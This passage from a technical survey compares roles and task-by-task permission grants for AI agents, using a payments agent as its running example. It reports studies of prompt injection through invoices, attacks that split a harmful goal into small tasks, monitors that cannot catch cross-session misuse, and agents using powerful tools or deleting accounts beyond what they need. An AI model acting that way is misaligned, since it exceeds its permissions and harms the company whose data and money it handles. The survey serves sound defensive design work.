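A second objection is that neither roles nor simple task grants control the order of operations. To query a mismatched invoice, the payments agent has to read the supplier's record for the contact address and then send an email, the same combination that can leak bank details. Each step is legitimate, but a list of permissions can't express that the second becomes dangerous after the first. The original role model left ordering to a separate mechanism, and a basic task grant doesn't supply one.

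Muruaga (2026) proposes such a mechanism in *Bounded Agents*, under the name composition closure. Software outside the model sorts every action into a type, such as reading confidential data or sending a message outside the company, and records which types the agent has used in the session. Let *H* be the set of types used so far and *X* a list of forbidden pairs. A new action of type *a* can go ahead only if

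{*a*, *b*} ∉ *X* for every *b* in *H*

Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden result if each one requires both actions of at least one pair on the list, and the list stays fixed during the session. When the agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is already in *H*, so the system refuses. The proof also assumes that the system checks actions one at a time. Otherwise, two agents working together could each complete half of a pair at the same moment.

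Completing the list is the hard part. An agent can get around a rule against reading text and then emailing it by copying the text into a file and passing the file to someone inside the company. Muruaga therefore adds forbidden sequences of three or more steps. Across the six test settings, three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences covered the results the rules were meant to prevent. The list grows with the number of forbidden results, so adding another email tool doesn't require a new rule.

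For the payments agent, a rule against combining reading supplier records with sending outside email would block every supplier query. Muruaga lets the declared purpose of a session lift a forbidden pair, but that would reopen the leak. A better solution is to split "read supplier record" into one permission for contact details and another for bank details, and forbid only the bank details permission from being combined with outside email. Noyan recommends a similar split for the database permission that the classifier could not handle well.

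The timing of the check matters too. Noyan tested rules that remove one permission of a forbidden pair before the task begins. When applied to a whole role, these rules blocked many legitimate tasks, because a role often contains both permissions for use in different tasks. Almost none of those blocked tasks would have used both. Noyan concludes that the system should step in only when the agent attempts the second action, but did not build that version.

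Task grants can carry rules of this kind. The tokens in *AGENTCAP* (2026) include an expiry time, a maximum number of calls, prerequisites and forbidden combinations. A token for the payments agent could allow one draft payment, and only after the agent has compared the invoice with its order. A company could attach the same rules to a standing role, though, and Muruaga presents composition closure as an addition to role-based control. The objection from sequences therefore counts against plain lists of permissions, and it favours task grants only where the right exceptions differ from task to task.

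Some violations escape even a check that remembers the whole session. Suppose the company allows the agent to use suppliers' confidential financial data to check payments but not to bargain over prices. The agent asks a struggling supplier for a discount but not a healthy one with an identical invoice. Neither session looks wrong on its own, and only comparing them suggests that the agent used the data to bargain. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor that judges each action separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. None of the six safeguards it surveyed compares one session with another. The alternative is to accept false alarms, for example by forbidding all outside email after the agent has read financial data. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports an observed case in which a monitor missed harm done through an authorised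 action.

### Granting effects

Wei and Xiong would replace permissions to use an interface, such as the email tool, with effects, which specify the consequences allowed. Each effect names an action, the resource it concerns, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. For a supplier query, the agent might be allowed to read one invoice, its order and the supplier's contact details, and to send a question about that invoice to the supplier's address on file.

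Each tool needs an effect contract, a signed list of everything that a call could cause, including effects on third parties. Let *contract*(*c*) be that list for a particular call *c*, and let *F* be the effects that the task allows. The checkpoint permits the call only if

*contract*(*c*) ⊆ *F*

If an invoice contains hidden instructions to copy in a stranger and the agent follows them, the call now includes a disclosure outside *F*, so the checkpoint blocks the call. Wei and Xiong prove more generally that nothing the agent reads can enlarge the set of permitted effects. Malicious text can still influence which permitted effects happen and how often. For example, it could make the agent send the supplier the same question five times or not at all.

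Checking the recipient doesn't stop the agent from putting one supplier's bank details in an email to another. To prevent this, Wei and Xiong label data, and anything derived from labelled data inherits its restrictions. This is difficult with a language model, since whatever it writes may depend on anything it has read. If every email inherits every label, an agent that has seen confidential bank details can no longer write to suppliers. Muruaga considers it infeasible to track individual pieces of data through such a model, so *Bounded Agents* works with broad types of action. Under either approach, the payments agent is safer if it never sees bank details while handling a supplier query.

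The proof also assumes that the contracts are accurate and that every effect passes through a checkpoint. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that contracts for outside services can be wrong, because they are based on manifests, code analysis and observed behaviour. They have not measured the system in use. They would also require fresh human approval for irreversible effects, including payments and disclosures. Every email the payments agent sends to a supplier is a disclosure, so Maria might have to approve dozens a week. Wei and Xiong describe the fatigue from these requests as a security weakness.

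### Limits that outlast a task

Granting permissions by task lets attackers divide a harmful goal into small tasks that each look acceptable. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking parts that together break the rules. The attack had a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios. Tallam adds that the problem can arise without an attacker, when one agent combines data that two others were each allowed to retrieve. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists how to limit such aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

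If each task allows payments of up to $5,000, an attacker who sends 40 separate invoices can get the agent to draft $200,000 in payments without exceeding any task's limit. Wei and Xiong propose keeping a running total across tasks and counting new grants against it. Muruaga's record of past actions would need a similar extension because it resets with each session, so an agent could read confidential data in one session and send it in another.

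Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem with agents that share a limit. If a user authorises one purchase and the agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item, they can buy two. The system has to reserve the purchase for one agent before the other can claim it. Retries can also cause duplicates. An ordinary program repeats a failed request under the same reference number, so the receiving service can recognise the duplicate, but an agent may rewrite the request or use a different tool, and the company could then pay the same invoice twice.

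To prevent this, the company has to keep totals and records of unfinished payments after the task's permissions expire, and attach them to an account that still exists when the next task begins. Even if the company grants every permission by task, the payments agent therefore needs a lasting identity or has to work under the lasting account of a user such as Maria.

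## How much protection a role gives, compared with task-by-task permissions

Most supporters of task-by-task permissions keep a role as an outer limit, so a company mainly needs to know how much protection each adds. In Noyan's September 2026 evaluation, department roles removed 27.9% of the exposure that comes from giving an agent every permission, and roles combined with a task classifier removed 84.4%. The size of this gap depends heavily on how broad the roles were and on what the measure counts.

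### 600 office tasks

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used a language model to write 600 tasks, each a request that an employee in one of six departments might send to an agent. The model read the policy of an invented software company but not the list of 15 permissions, so it could not tailor the tasks to them. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needed, typically two to four. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and kept the other 100 for testing.

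Each permission *p* has a weight *w*(*p*) of 3, 2 or 1, depending on its risk. If *G* is the set of permissions an agent holds, its exposure is

*exposure*(*G*) = Σ { *w*(*p*) : *p* ∈ *G* }

Four permissions have weight 3, eight have weight 2 and three have weight 1, so an agent with all of them scores 12 + 16 + 3 = 31. The 100 test tasks gave these averages:

| Permissions granted | Average exposure | Share of the 31 removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
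|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Department role | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier alone | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role and classifier together | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The role removes 8.65 points and leaves 22.35. The classifier then removes another 17.5 points, or 78.3% of what the role left.

On this legitimate work, adding the role to the classifier gained only 0.2 percentage points. The gain came from two tasks in which the role blocked a permission that the classifier had granted. Both tasks needed that permission, so the role added nothing useful.

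### What the measure counts

The percentages include every permission removed, even those a task needs, so an agent with no permissions would score 100% despite being unable to do any work.

Noyan's other figures allow a rough correction. The classifier's unnecessary grants averaged 0.53 points per task, so about 4.32 of the 4.85 points left at the end came from permissions the tasks needed. The role has to leave those 4.32 points in place too, so at most 18 of its 22.35 points were excess. By this reckoning, the classifier cut the excess from roughly 18 points to half a point, a larger improvement than in the headline figures. Even a perfect system could not have scored much above 85%, because the permissions the tasks needed make up about 15% of the 31 points.

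The role and classifier together also removed at least one necessary permission from 23 of the 100 tasks, which would have failed or waited for a person to grant it. At that rate, a payments agent that handles 100 invoices a week would be interrupted on about 23 of them.

Before running the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real deployment. The system had to interrupt fewer than 10% of tasks by withholding a permission they needed, and its precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest reached a precision of 0.94 but interrupted 27% of tasks, while the loosest interrupted 16% with a precision of 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only six examples, interrupted 10% of tasks at its loosest setting, but its precision fell to 0.70. The most useful change was using a fixed list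 instead of the classifier to decide one permission, sending email outside the company. This raised precision to 0.94 and cut interruptions from 21% to 18%.

Errors in the labels make these results less certain. One reviewer relabelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, and disagreed with the model about at least one permission in 20 of them. After checking again, the reviewer attributed ten of the disagreements to human error and eight to the model, and could not settle two. After those corrections, the model's labels were completely right for only 85% of the tasks. Some of the 23 interruptions and some of the successes may therefore be due to labelling errors.

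Open-ended work could also go worse than the test suggests, because the classifier reads only the opening request. Noyan gives the example of an agent investigating a fault. It starts by reading a ticket, finds it must inspect the code, and then has to run the code to reproduce the problem. The payments agent would have the same problem if it set out to pay an invoice that turned out not to match its order, because its grant would cover drafting a payment but not emailing the supplier.

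### How broad the roles were

The 27.9% reduction depends entirely on how broadly Noyan's roles were drawn, not on what the individual tasks required. Exposure ranges from 16 points for the legal department to 26 for engineering and security, so the legal role removes 48% of the total and the engineering role only 16%. Weighting each department's score by its share of the tasks gives an average of exactly 22.35, which is 27.9% below the total.

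Some of that breadth came from widening roles to cover requests that fell outside them. In the first version of the dataset, 46 requests needed a permission outside the department's role. Noyan judged most of these requests realistic and widened several roles, for example by letting three more departments read email. After these changes and two clarifications of the policy, only three such requests remained. Companies widen real roles in much the same way, which leaves them with roles that rarely block legitimate work but protect less.

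These roles were also meant for people. Every agent in the test worked on behalf of an employee and inherited the permissions of that employee's department. Noyan left out agents that run on their own, and recommends giving each one a separate limit on permissions for its job.

In the payments agent example, suppose each of the company's seven high-risk permissions has weight 3 and each of the three reading permissions has weight 1, for a total of 24. The agent's five-permission role scores 9, so it removes 62.5% of the exposure. A grant for paying one matching invoice scores 6 and removes 75%. The task grant therefore removes only a third of the exposure the role leaves, compared with 78.3% in Noyan's test. If the company had instead given the agent a finance role with all ten permissions, the role would have removed nothing, and the entire 75% reduction would have come from the task grant.

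In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that roles can be much tighter than Noyan's. They took tools away from agents in a resettable test environment, checked which tasks the agents could still finish, and built roles from the results. Each role had 78.3% fewer tools than full access, and agents with these roles completed 78.2% of their tasks. The blast radius, the share of high-risk operations that a compromised agent can reach, fell from 100% to 15.9%. The comparison with Noyan is loose because the tasks and the measure were different. The system also chooses a role for each task by reading the task's description, so it works partly like a classifier, and someone could likewise manipulate it through the description.

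### When an attacker writes the description

Noyan tested only legitimate tasks, so the results don't cover manipulated task descriptions, a known weakness of the classifier. Such descriptions cannot change a department's role.

If an attacker completely fooled the classifier, the classifier would grant everything the role allows, and average exposure would rise from 4.85 to 22.35. Without a role, it would rise to 31. The role that seemed to add 0.2 percentage points would then reduce exposure by 8.65 points, more than a quarter of the 31. Noyan argues that a backup safeguard should be tested with the other safeguards switched off, because its value is invisible while they work. He makes this argument about rules against forbidden combinations, but it applies equally well to roles.

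On these averages, a classifier alone would leave agents more exposed than a role alone only if attackers fooled it completely in more than about two-thirds of all tasks. But averages are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one task with the right permission, and only a role can rule that permission out for every task.

### Forbidden pairs

Noyan also tested rules against holding certain pairs of permissions, an idea related to mutually exclusive roles, which no user may hold together. The rules cover three pairs:

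- reading the database and making web requests
- reading the database and sending email outside the company
- opening an uploaded file and making web requests

If an agent would hold both permissions in a pair, the rule removes the one that could send information out. Two of the rules exempt departments that need both permissions for their normal work.

These rules changed nothing when applied after the classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair to a department that lacked an exemption. The exemptions were necessary because, without them, the rules removed a permission in seven of the 100 test tasks, and the classifier had been right to grant it in six of those. The share of interrupted tasks also rose from 23% to 28%.

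Noyan then assumed that an attacker had bypassed the classifier, and applied the rules to each department's whole role.

| Department | Exposure under the role | Exposure after the rules | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Data and analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Customer success | 21 | 21 | 0% | 0% |
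| Finance | 19 | 19 | 0% | 0% |
| Legal and compliance | 16 | 16 | 0% | 0% |

This trade-off is poor for the analysts, who lose nearly a third of their legitimate tasks for a 13.6% reduction in exposure. Every department's role includes permission to open uploaded files, so the third rule removes web access from an analyst's agent even when nobody has uploaded anything. The rules blocked 57 tasks across the company, and 56 of them did not use both permissions of the pair. Noyan would therefore rather intervene only when an agent attempts the second action.

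A department with a zero in the table can still be unsafe. Finance's role includes both reading the database and emailing outsiders, and the rule exempts Finance because its staff write to auditors and vendors. A payments agent with that role could email suppliers' bank details to an outsider, which is the kind of leak the rule is meant to prevent.

### Whether agents use privilege they do not need

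Exposure measures what an agent could do. Experiments on how agents choose tools suggest that many agents sometimes use permissions they don't need, so a broad role can be dangerous even without an attack.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested agents in 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the ordinary tools could return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

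Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did worst of the eleven models, at 64.9%. Five others exceeded 30%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were much more likely to choose powerful tools after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Suppose the payments agent also had an administrator's tool that writes directly to the accounts database. If the normal tool for drafting payments timed out, the agent might enter the payment directly in the database and skip the system's checks. This could happen without an attack, and the payment might even be correct. A role without the database tool prevents this as well as task-by-task permissions do.

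General safety training doesn't stop models from choosing more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* also tested two models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more often afterwards, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training specifically to choose the less powerful tool worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

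A remedy that takes less effort is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios in October with eight models. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Each ordinary tool failed the first time and worked the second.

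The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% in Qwen3.5-397B. Notes of the same length about response times did not reduce them in any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. However, most of the improvement came from agents delaying their use of powerful tools. In Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios in which the agent tried all three ordinary tools once and then switched to a powerful one rose by 15.1 points.

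The original measure doesn't count those later switches to a powerful tool, although an ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. This makes some models look much more careful than they are. Without the notes, Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18% of scenarios by the original measure, but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Even with the combination that worked best for each model, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without a powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such notes can supplement enforced limits but can't replace them.

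Both studies used simulated tools and far more errors than a well-run accounts system would produce. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, two of the three models they retested used a powerful tool in only 6% and 8% of scenarios. Stronger models have since appeared, so the exact rates are probably out of date. A cautious model may also stop before finishing a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in 7.9% of scenarios, but it usually gave up after the ordinary tools failed once each, and it completed 19.9% of the tasks.

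Agents use excess permissions far more often when an attacker directs them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 carefully crafted attacks on each of four models in each of two set-ups. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when agents decided one step at a time and 79.05% when they planned first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complex instructions.

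### An experiment that would settle the comparison

None of these studies compares a role with a task grant while someone is attacking the agent. A decisive experiment would test the same payments agent under attack with four arrangements: a broad department role, a narrow role for its own job, a task grant from a classifier, and that same grant limited to the permissions in the narrow role.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* compares permission arrangements by recording one request from the model and submitting the identical request under each arrangement. Agents behave differently from run to run, so in separate runs an agent might try to delete a file under one arrangement and only read it under another, making the first look worse by chance. The study used 128 scenarios, a quarter of them about payments, and five small models. After the models had read malicious instructions, between 8.9%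 and 37.8% of their decisions did harm under broad credentials, compared with none under credentials limited to the task.

That result shows that correct task limits hold even when the model has been deceived. The researcher wrote the limits by hand, so it doesn't show that a classifier would find the correct ones. The study also didn't include a role for comparison. Depending on the model, agents found a safe next step after 54% to 100% of refusals, but the study didn't check whether they finished the task properly.

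The experiment would also need a fairer measure than the share of permissions removed. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can leave excess access unused throughout a normal run, so watching what it does is not enough. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, instead generate a set of possible tool calls for each task and ask the access system whether it would allow each one. Let *N* be the calls that the task doesn't need, *A* the calls that the system allows, and *w*(*c*) the harm that call *c* could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible payment. Then

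*leakage* = Σ { *w*(*c*) : *c* ∈ *N* ∩ *A* } ÷ Σ { *w*(*c*) : *c* ∈ *N* }

A second score, sufficiency, is the share of needed calls that the system allows. A system that refuses every call has no leakage, but its sufficiency is zero.

The test calls have to vary the amounts and recipients as well as the tools. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to raise a standing rent payment. A malicious instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect the user's Spotify subscription payment to the attacker. A perfect list of the tools each task needs had a leakage of 35.5% and allowed 99 of 609 calls that attackers wanted. A perfect list that also fixed the details of each call had a leakage of 0.2% and allowed one of those calls. A task grant that only names tools may protect the payments agent little better than a narrow role with the same tools.

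Real systems fall between these two extremes. Progent uses a language model to write rules for each task, covering both tools and their details. It had a leakage of about 10% and allowed 90% of the needed calls. A comparison with roles should use task-by-task grants of this quality, since no company will have perfect ones.

Finally, some attacks should be placed in invoices that the agent opens after the system has fixed its permissions, and others in the task description. Task grants will probably do well against the invoice attacks, and the other attacks would show how often attackers can get a classifier to grant the permissions they want. The needs of some tasks should change halfway through, and the researchers should record how much staff time the extra approvals take. If the narrow role leaked only slightly more than the task grant, the company could reasonably do without a classifier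 for its payments agent. A general-purpose assistant would need its own test, because no narrow role would cover its work.

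## How small a role should be

A narrow role may protect the payments agent nearly as well as task-by-task permissions, so the company has to decide how narrow to make it. Smaller roles limit the damage from a mistake or an attack, but they give administrators more roles to manage and can leave an agent without a permission it needs.

### Counting what an agent could damage

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation. To compare roles, it is easier to count high-risk permissions. If *H* is the set of all high-risk permissions and *R* is the set of permissions in a role, then

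*blast radius*(*R*) = |*R* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*H*|

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. The company's accounts system has seven high-risk permissions, which gives these results:

| Role | High-risk permissions in it | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| All ten permissions | All seven | 7/7 (100%) |
| The agent's five-permission role | Draft payment, email outside the company | 2/7 (29%) |
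| Payment drafting (three reading permissions and "draft payment") | Draft payment | 1/7 (14%) |
| Accounts reader (three reading permissions) | None | 0/7 (0%) |

An agent with only the payment-drafting role could draft a bad payment if a malicious invoice deceived it, but it could do nothing else on the high-risk list.

The count of operations a role can reach is too low if other software acts on what the agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats any service that will act on the agent's behalf as part of the blast radius. If the accounts system automatically approves and releases every draft under $500, the payment-drafting role effectively reaches three of the seven operations for those payments.

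A count of high-risk tools can also be too high, because an attacker who takes over one tool may be unable to reach another. Luo and colleagues therefore map which tools can feed their output into which others, and count only the high-risk tools an attacker could reach from a given starting point. In 200 test cases, the map included 93.8% of the tools that were actually reachable. In all seven cases it missed, an agent passed on a credential in ordinary language.

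A simple count also treats drafting a payment as just as dangerous as releasing one. Muruaga instead gives each resource a number from 0 to 1 for the damage it could do, and gives the agent a budget that its actions use up. A resource is within the blast radius only if the agent has permission to use it and its number is no higher than the remaining budget. Suppose the company sets "draft payment" at 0.2, "email outside the company" at 0.3 and the budget at 0.6. After two drafts, the agent has 0.2 left, so it can draft one more payment but can't send an email. This is more realistic than a count, but people can argue about the numbers, whereas anyone can check that one of a role's seven permissions is high-risk.

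### The smallest meaningful unit of work

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) advises companies to design roles around tasks instead of teams or organisation charts. Each role should match one of "the smallest meaningful units of work", such as summarising labelled documents or creating a draft support ticket. The guidance warns against bundling unrelated permissions just to make administration easier. For the payments agent, the units could be matching an invoice to its order, drafting a payment and sending a query to a supplier.

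Roles can't be narrower than the tools they contain. If the only way to read an invoice is a tool that runs any database query, a role for reading invoices gives access to the whole database. In October 2026, Microsoft published an example of an invoice review agent with a much narrower tool. The tool can read one approved invoice at a time from a single storage container, up to 20 times per run. It can't list all the invoices, or upload, overwrite or delete any.

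A role can be too small to work with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a review of a year of agent deployments inside one organisation, which found that broad permissions let small mistakes do great damage, but overly narrow ones left agents reasoning from incomplete information. A payments agent that can't read purchase orders, for example, might accept an invoice with an inflated price. Removing its read access wouldn't reduce the damage it could do, because reading an order is not a high-risk operation.

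Switching between small roles can also cause errors. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a paper by the developers of the product Skilder, tested agents that start with a list of roles and must load a role before using its tools. In one test, a single message asked for a cheaper subscription and a repair to a broken feature, which required two roles. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten trials when every tool was available from the start, but in only seven when it had to load the roles. Gemma 4 31B failed all ten trials with every tool available and succeeded in all ten with roles. Across six models, 35 of 60 trials succeeded with every tool available and 38 with roles. A company would therefore have to test its own model before dividing work into very small roles.

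### How small roles add up

An agent with several active roles has all the permissions in those roles. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, combines roles this way. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* gives the example of a user who can manage everything in a subscription and also has a read-only role for one group of resources within it. The read-only role has no effect. Similarly, giving the payments agent a small new role does not restrict a broad role it already has.

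Suppose the company adds four small roles to the agent over a year. Each includes the three reading permissions.

| Role added | High-risk permissions | Blast radius of this role | Blast radius of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | None | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| Payment drafting | Draft payment | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Supplier queries | Email outside the company | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Supplier maintenance | Create supplier, change supplier bank details | 2/7 | 4/7 |

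No single role has a blast radius above 2/7, but together the roles give the agent a blast radius of 4/7. The agent can create a fake supplier and draft a payment to that supplier, just as Maria can with both of her clerk roles active. The manager who approved each added role may have seen nothing wrong with it. In its July guidance, Microsoft therefore tells companies to analyse an agent's combined permissions as well as its individual roles.

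An agent can also gain access without an administrator assigning it a role. In documentation for Agent 365, its system for managing agents, Microsoft describes the access of agents with their own user identities as "persistent, accumulative". Any user can share a file with such an agent or forward an email to it, and the agent may later use the contents in a reply to someone else. A review of only the agent's roles could miss this access.

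Skilder's agents also keep the tools from earlier roles when they load new ones. By the end of a long session, an agent could have every role it is allowed to load, so the number of allowed roles can matter more than the size of each one. In another test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a user asked for ordinary support and then told the agent to delete user accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it. When agents had every tool, they carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 trials. When a coordinating agent could pass work to specialists, including one for system administration, this happened in three trials. It never happened when agents could not load the administrator role, or when the coordinator had no administration specialist to call. The tools were simulated, but the result shows that dividing permissions among several agents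 gives limited protection if one agent can call all the others.

The company could make the payments agent give up each role before it takes the next. Its blast radius at any moment would then be that of the active role, at most 2/7 in the example. But the agent would still remember what it had read, so it could read bank details under one role and email them under another. Starting a new session for each role would prevent this. A company can also use separate agents, and Microsoft recommends in its October example that agents with different responsibilities have separate identities. If one agent misbehaves, an administrator can then revoke its access without stopping the others.

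### Role explosion

Small roles quickly become numerous when a company also wants to limit where and on what each agent works. Suppose the company has agents in five jobs and operates in four regions. It has three environments, for development, testing and live work, and it classifies records as ordinary or confidential. With a separate role for every combination, it needs

5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 roles

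If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the 120 roles, a full review takes 30 hours. Opening a fifth region adds 30 roles, and a new permission for one job may have to be added to 24 of the existing 120. A role hierarchy would remove some of that repetition, but reviewers would still have to understand 120 roles.

*Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes how role explosion can leave a large organisation with thousands of roles. If access depends on *n* yes-or-no conditions, the organisation may need up to 2ⁿ roles, which is 1,024 for ten conditions. The paper proposes building roles only from the conditions that rarely change, such as a person's position or office, and using rules for those that change often, such as the time of day. With four stable conditions and six changing ones, the organisation needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64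 rules.

A parameterised role applies the same idea by leaving some details blank until an administrator assigns it. *A Service-Centric Approach to a Parameterized RBAC Service* uses a notation with three parts, the role's name, its permissions and its parameters. The company could replace its 120 roles with five, one for each job, and give each role three parameters. One assignment might be

(*payment drafting*, {three reading permissions, draft payment}, {region = Europe, environment = live, records = ordinary})

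A fifth region then requires a new value for one parameter and no new roles. Similarly, an Azure administrator who assigns a role also chooses its scope, from a single resource to a group of subscriptions. In the network system that Malik and colleagues describe, one role for network operators works only for datacentres whose names begin with one of three codes. Most of that system's refusals came from parameter checks. Those calls had already passed the tool and function checks, so a role without parameters would have allowed them.

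With parameters, a reviewer has only five roles to understand, but the 120 combinations still exist as values in the assignments. The reviewer must check those values too, since a careless "all regions" removes the restriction. Kuhn and colleagues recommend that such conditions only remove permissions from a role. An auditor can then find the most an agent could do by reading its role, without working through every rule. If rules can also add permissions, the auditor may have to run a large set of them in the same order as the system.

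Parameters can also limit amounts, though they don't improve an agent's judgement. In the Skilder tests, a support role allowed refunds of up to $500, and a customer demanded $1,200. The agent was supposed to pass the request to a person. No refund above $500 went through, but in nine of 60 trials the agent refunded $500 without the customer having agreed to the smaller amount. Without the limit, agents with direct access to the refund tool paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials.

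Sometimes a company can't list its small roles in advance. Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić (2025), in *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function*, describe this problem at Ericsson, which makes equipment for telephone networks. Some of the agents that manage a network are "grounding" agents, which keep a shared store of knowledge up to date. One might monitor customers' devices, another the network's layout and another its power consumption. A single role for all grounding agents would give each one more access than it needs. The agent that monitors power, for example, has no reason to read or change data about customers' devices. But the number of possible narrower roles has no limit, because it depends on what data the network's operators will want in future.

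Abdelrazek and colleagues keep one grounding role as a first limit and narrow it with details about each agent. When an agent registers, it lists the resources it will handle. The system turns this list into a profile and checks every later request against it. Another rule checks for entries that would cover everything. An agent that listed every resource individually would still pass that rule, so somebody has to judge whether the list fits the job. The paper describes a design and reports no test results.

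### When there is no smallest set of permissions

Least privilege seems to require giving an agent the smallest set of permissions that lets it do its job, but there may be no single smallest set. Software companies sell permissions in fixed packages, and a package often includes more than the buyer wants. Suppose the accounts system offered "draft payment" only in these two packages:

| Package | What it contains | Blast radius |
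|---|---|---|
| A | Three reading permissions, draft payment, change supplier bank details | 2/7 |
| B | Three reading permissions, draft payment, export ledger | 2/7 |

Both packages let the agent draft payments, and neither includes all of the other's permissions. Package A exposes the company to fraud, because a malicious invoice could redirect a supplier's money, while Package B exposes it to a leak of its full accounts. Both have the same number of high-risk permissions, so someone must decide which risk the company would rather take. A business with strict checks on new bank details might choose A, while one whose accounts contain little of interest to outsiders might choose B.

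Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu treats one set of permissions as smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first does and more. With *ops*(*F*) for all the operations that a set of permissions *F* allows, *F* is smaller than *G* if

*ops*(*F*) ⊂ *ops*(*G*)

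A set is minimal for a task if it is sufficient for that task and no smaller set is. Packages A and B are both minimal, and Xu calls such sets incomparable.

For Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft 365 data such as email and files, 29.8%, 30.7% or 33.3% of tasks had no single smallest set of permissions, depending on how the software signs in. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks, while the other two come from more than 400 each. For Google's services, which have more finely divided permissions, the figure was 3.2%. Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so the rates may be different for a working agent.

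The choice can make a large difference. To edit a message in Microsoft Teams, an agent can use permissions that reach 6 operations or an incomparable set that reaches 265. Most reviewers would easily choose the first. Managing the list of registered applications in Microsoft Graph is a harder case. One permission reaches 243 operations, 153 of which can change something, while the alternative reaches 297, of which only 20 can. Xu compared such pairs by four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether they include administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7% to 23.4% of those in the two main Graph modes, at least two of the measures ranked the two options in opposite orders.

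Microsoft's risk scores are too coarse for many of these comparisons. Microsoft rates nearly every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but in those two modes it gave both members the same rating in 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs. It also did so in about 61% of pairs in which one set was plainly larger.

The company also should not leave the choice to the agent. Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger permission sets and told them to choose the one that granted the least extra authority. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good by all four measures and better by at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

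Vendors could solve the problem by selling a package containing only what A and B have in common. Until then, many companies will have to work with overly broad permissions. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a survey of outside applications for Microsoft 365, found that many request access across a customer's whole organisation, such as the right to read and change its entire directory.

### A test for splitting or merging roles

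An administrator can test a role by listing its tasks and the permissions each one uses. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a similar check, in which the designer groups related processes into a role and splits the role if it gives access to data those processes don't need. The paper treats small roles as good practice, not a logical necessity, since one agent could fill every role.

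The administrator can then decide as follows:

| What the list shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Different tasks use different high-risk permissions, and software can keep the new roles from being active together | Split the role |
| Two roles have the same permissions but cover different regions, environments or amounts | Merge them and add a parameter |
| The agent needs both roles active for nearly every task | Merge them, unless different parties should hold them so that nobody acts alone |
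| Splitting would remove only harmless information that the agent needs for its decisions | Leave the role whole |

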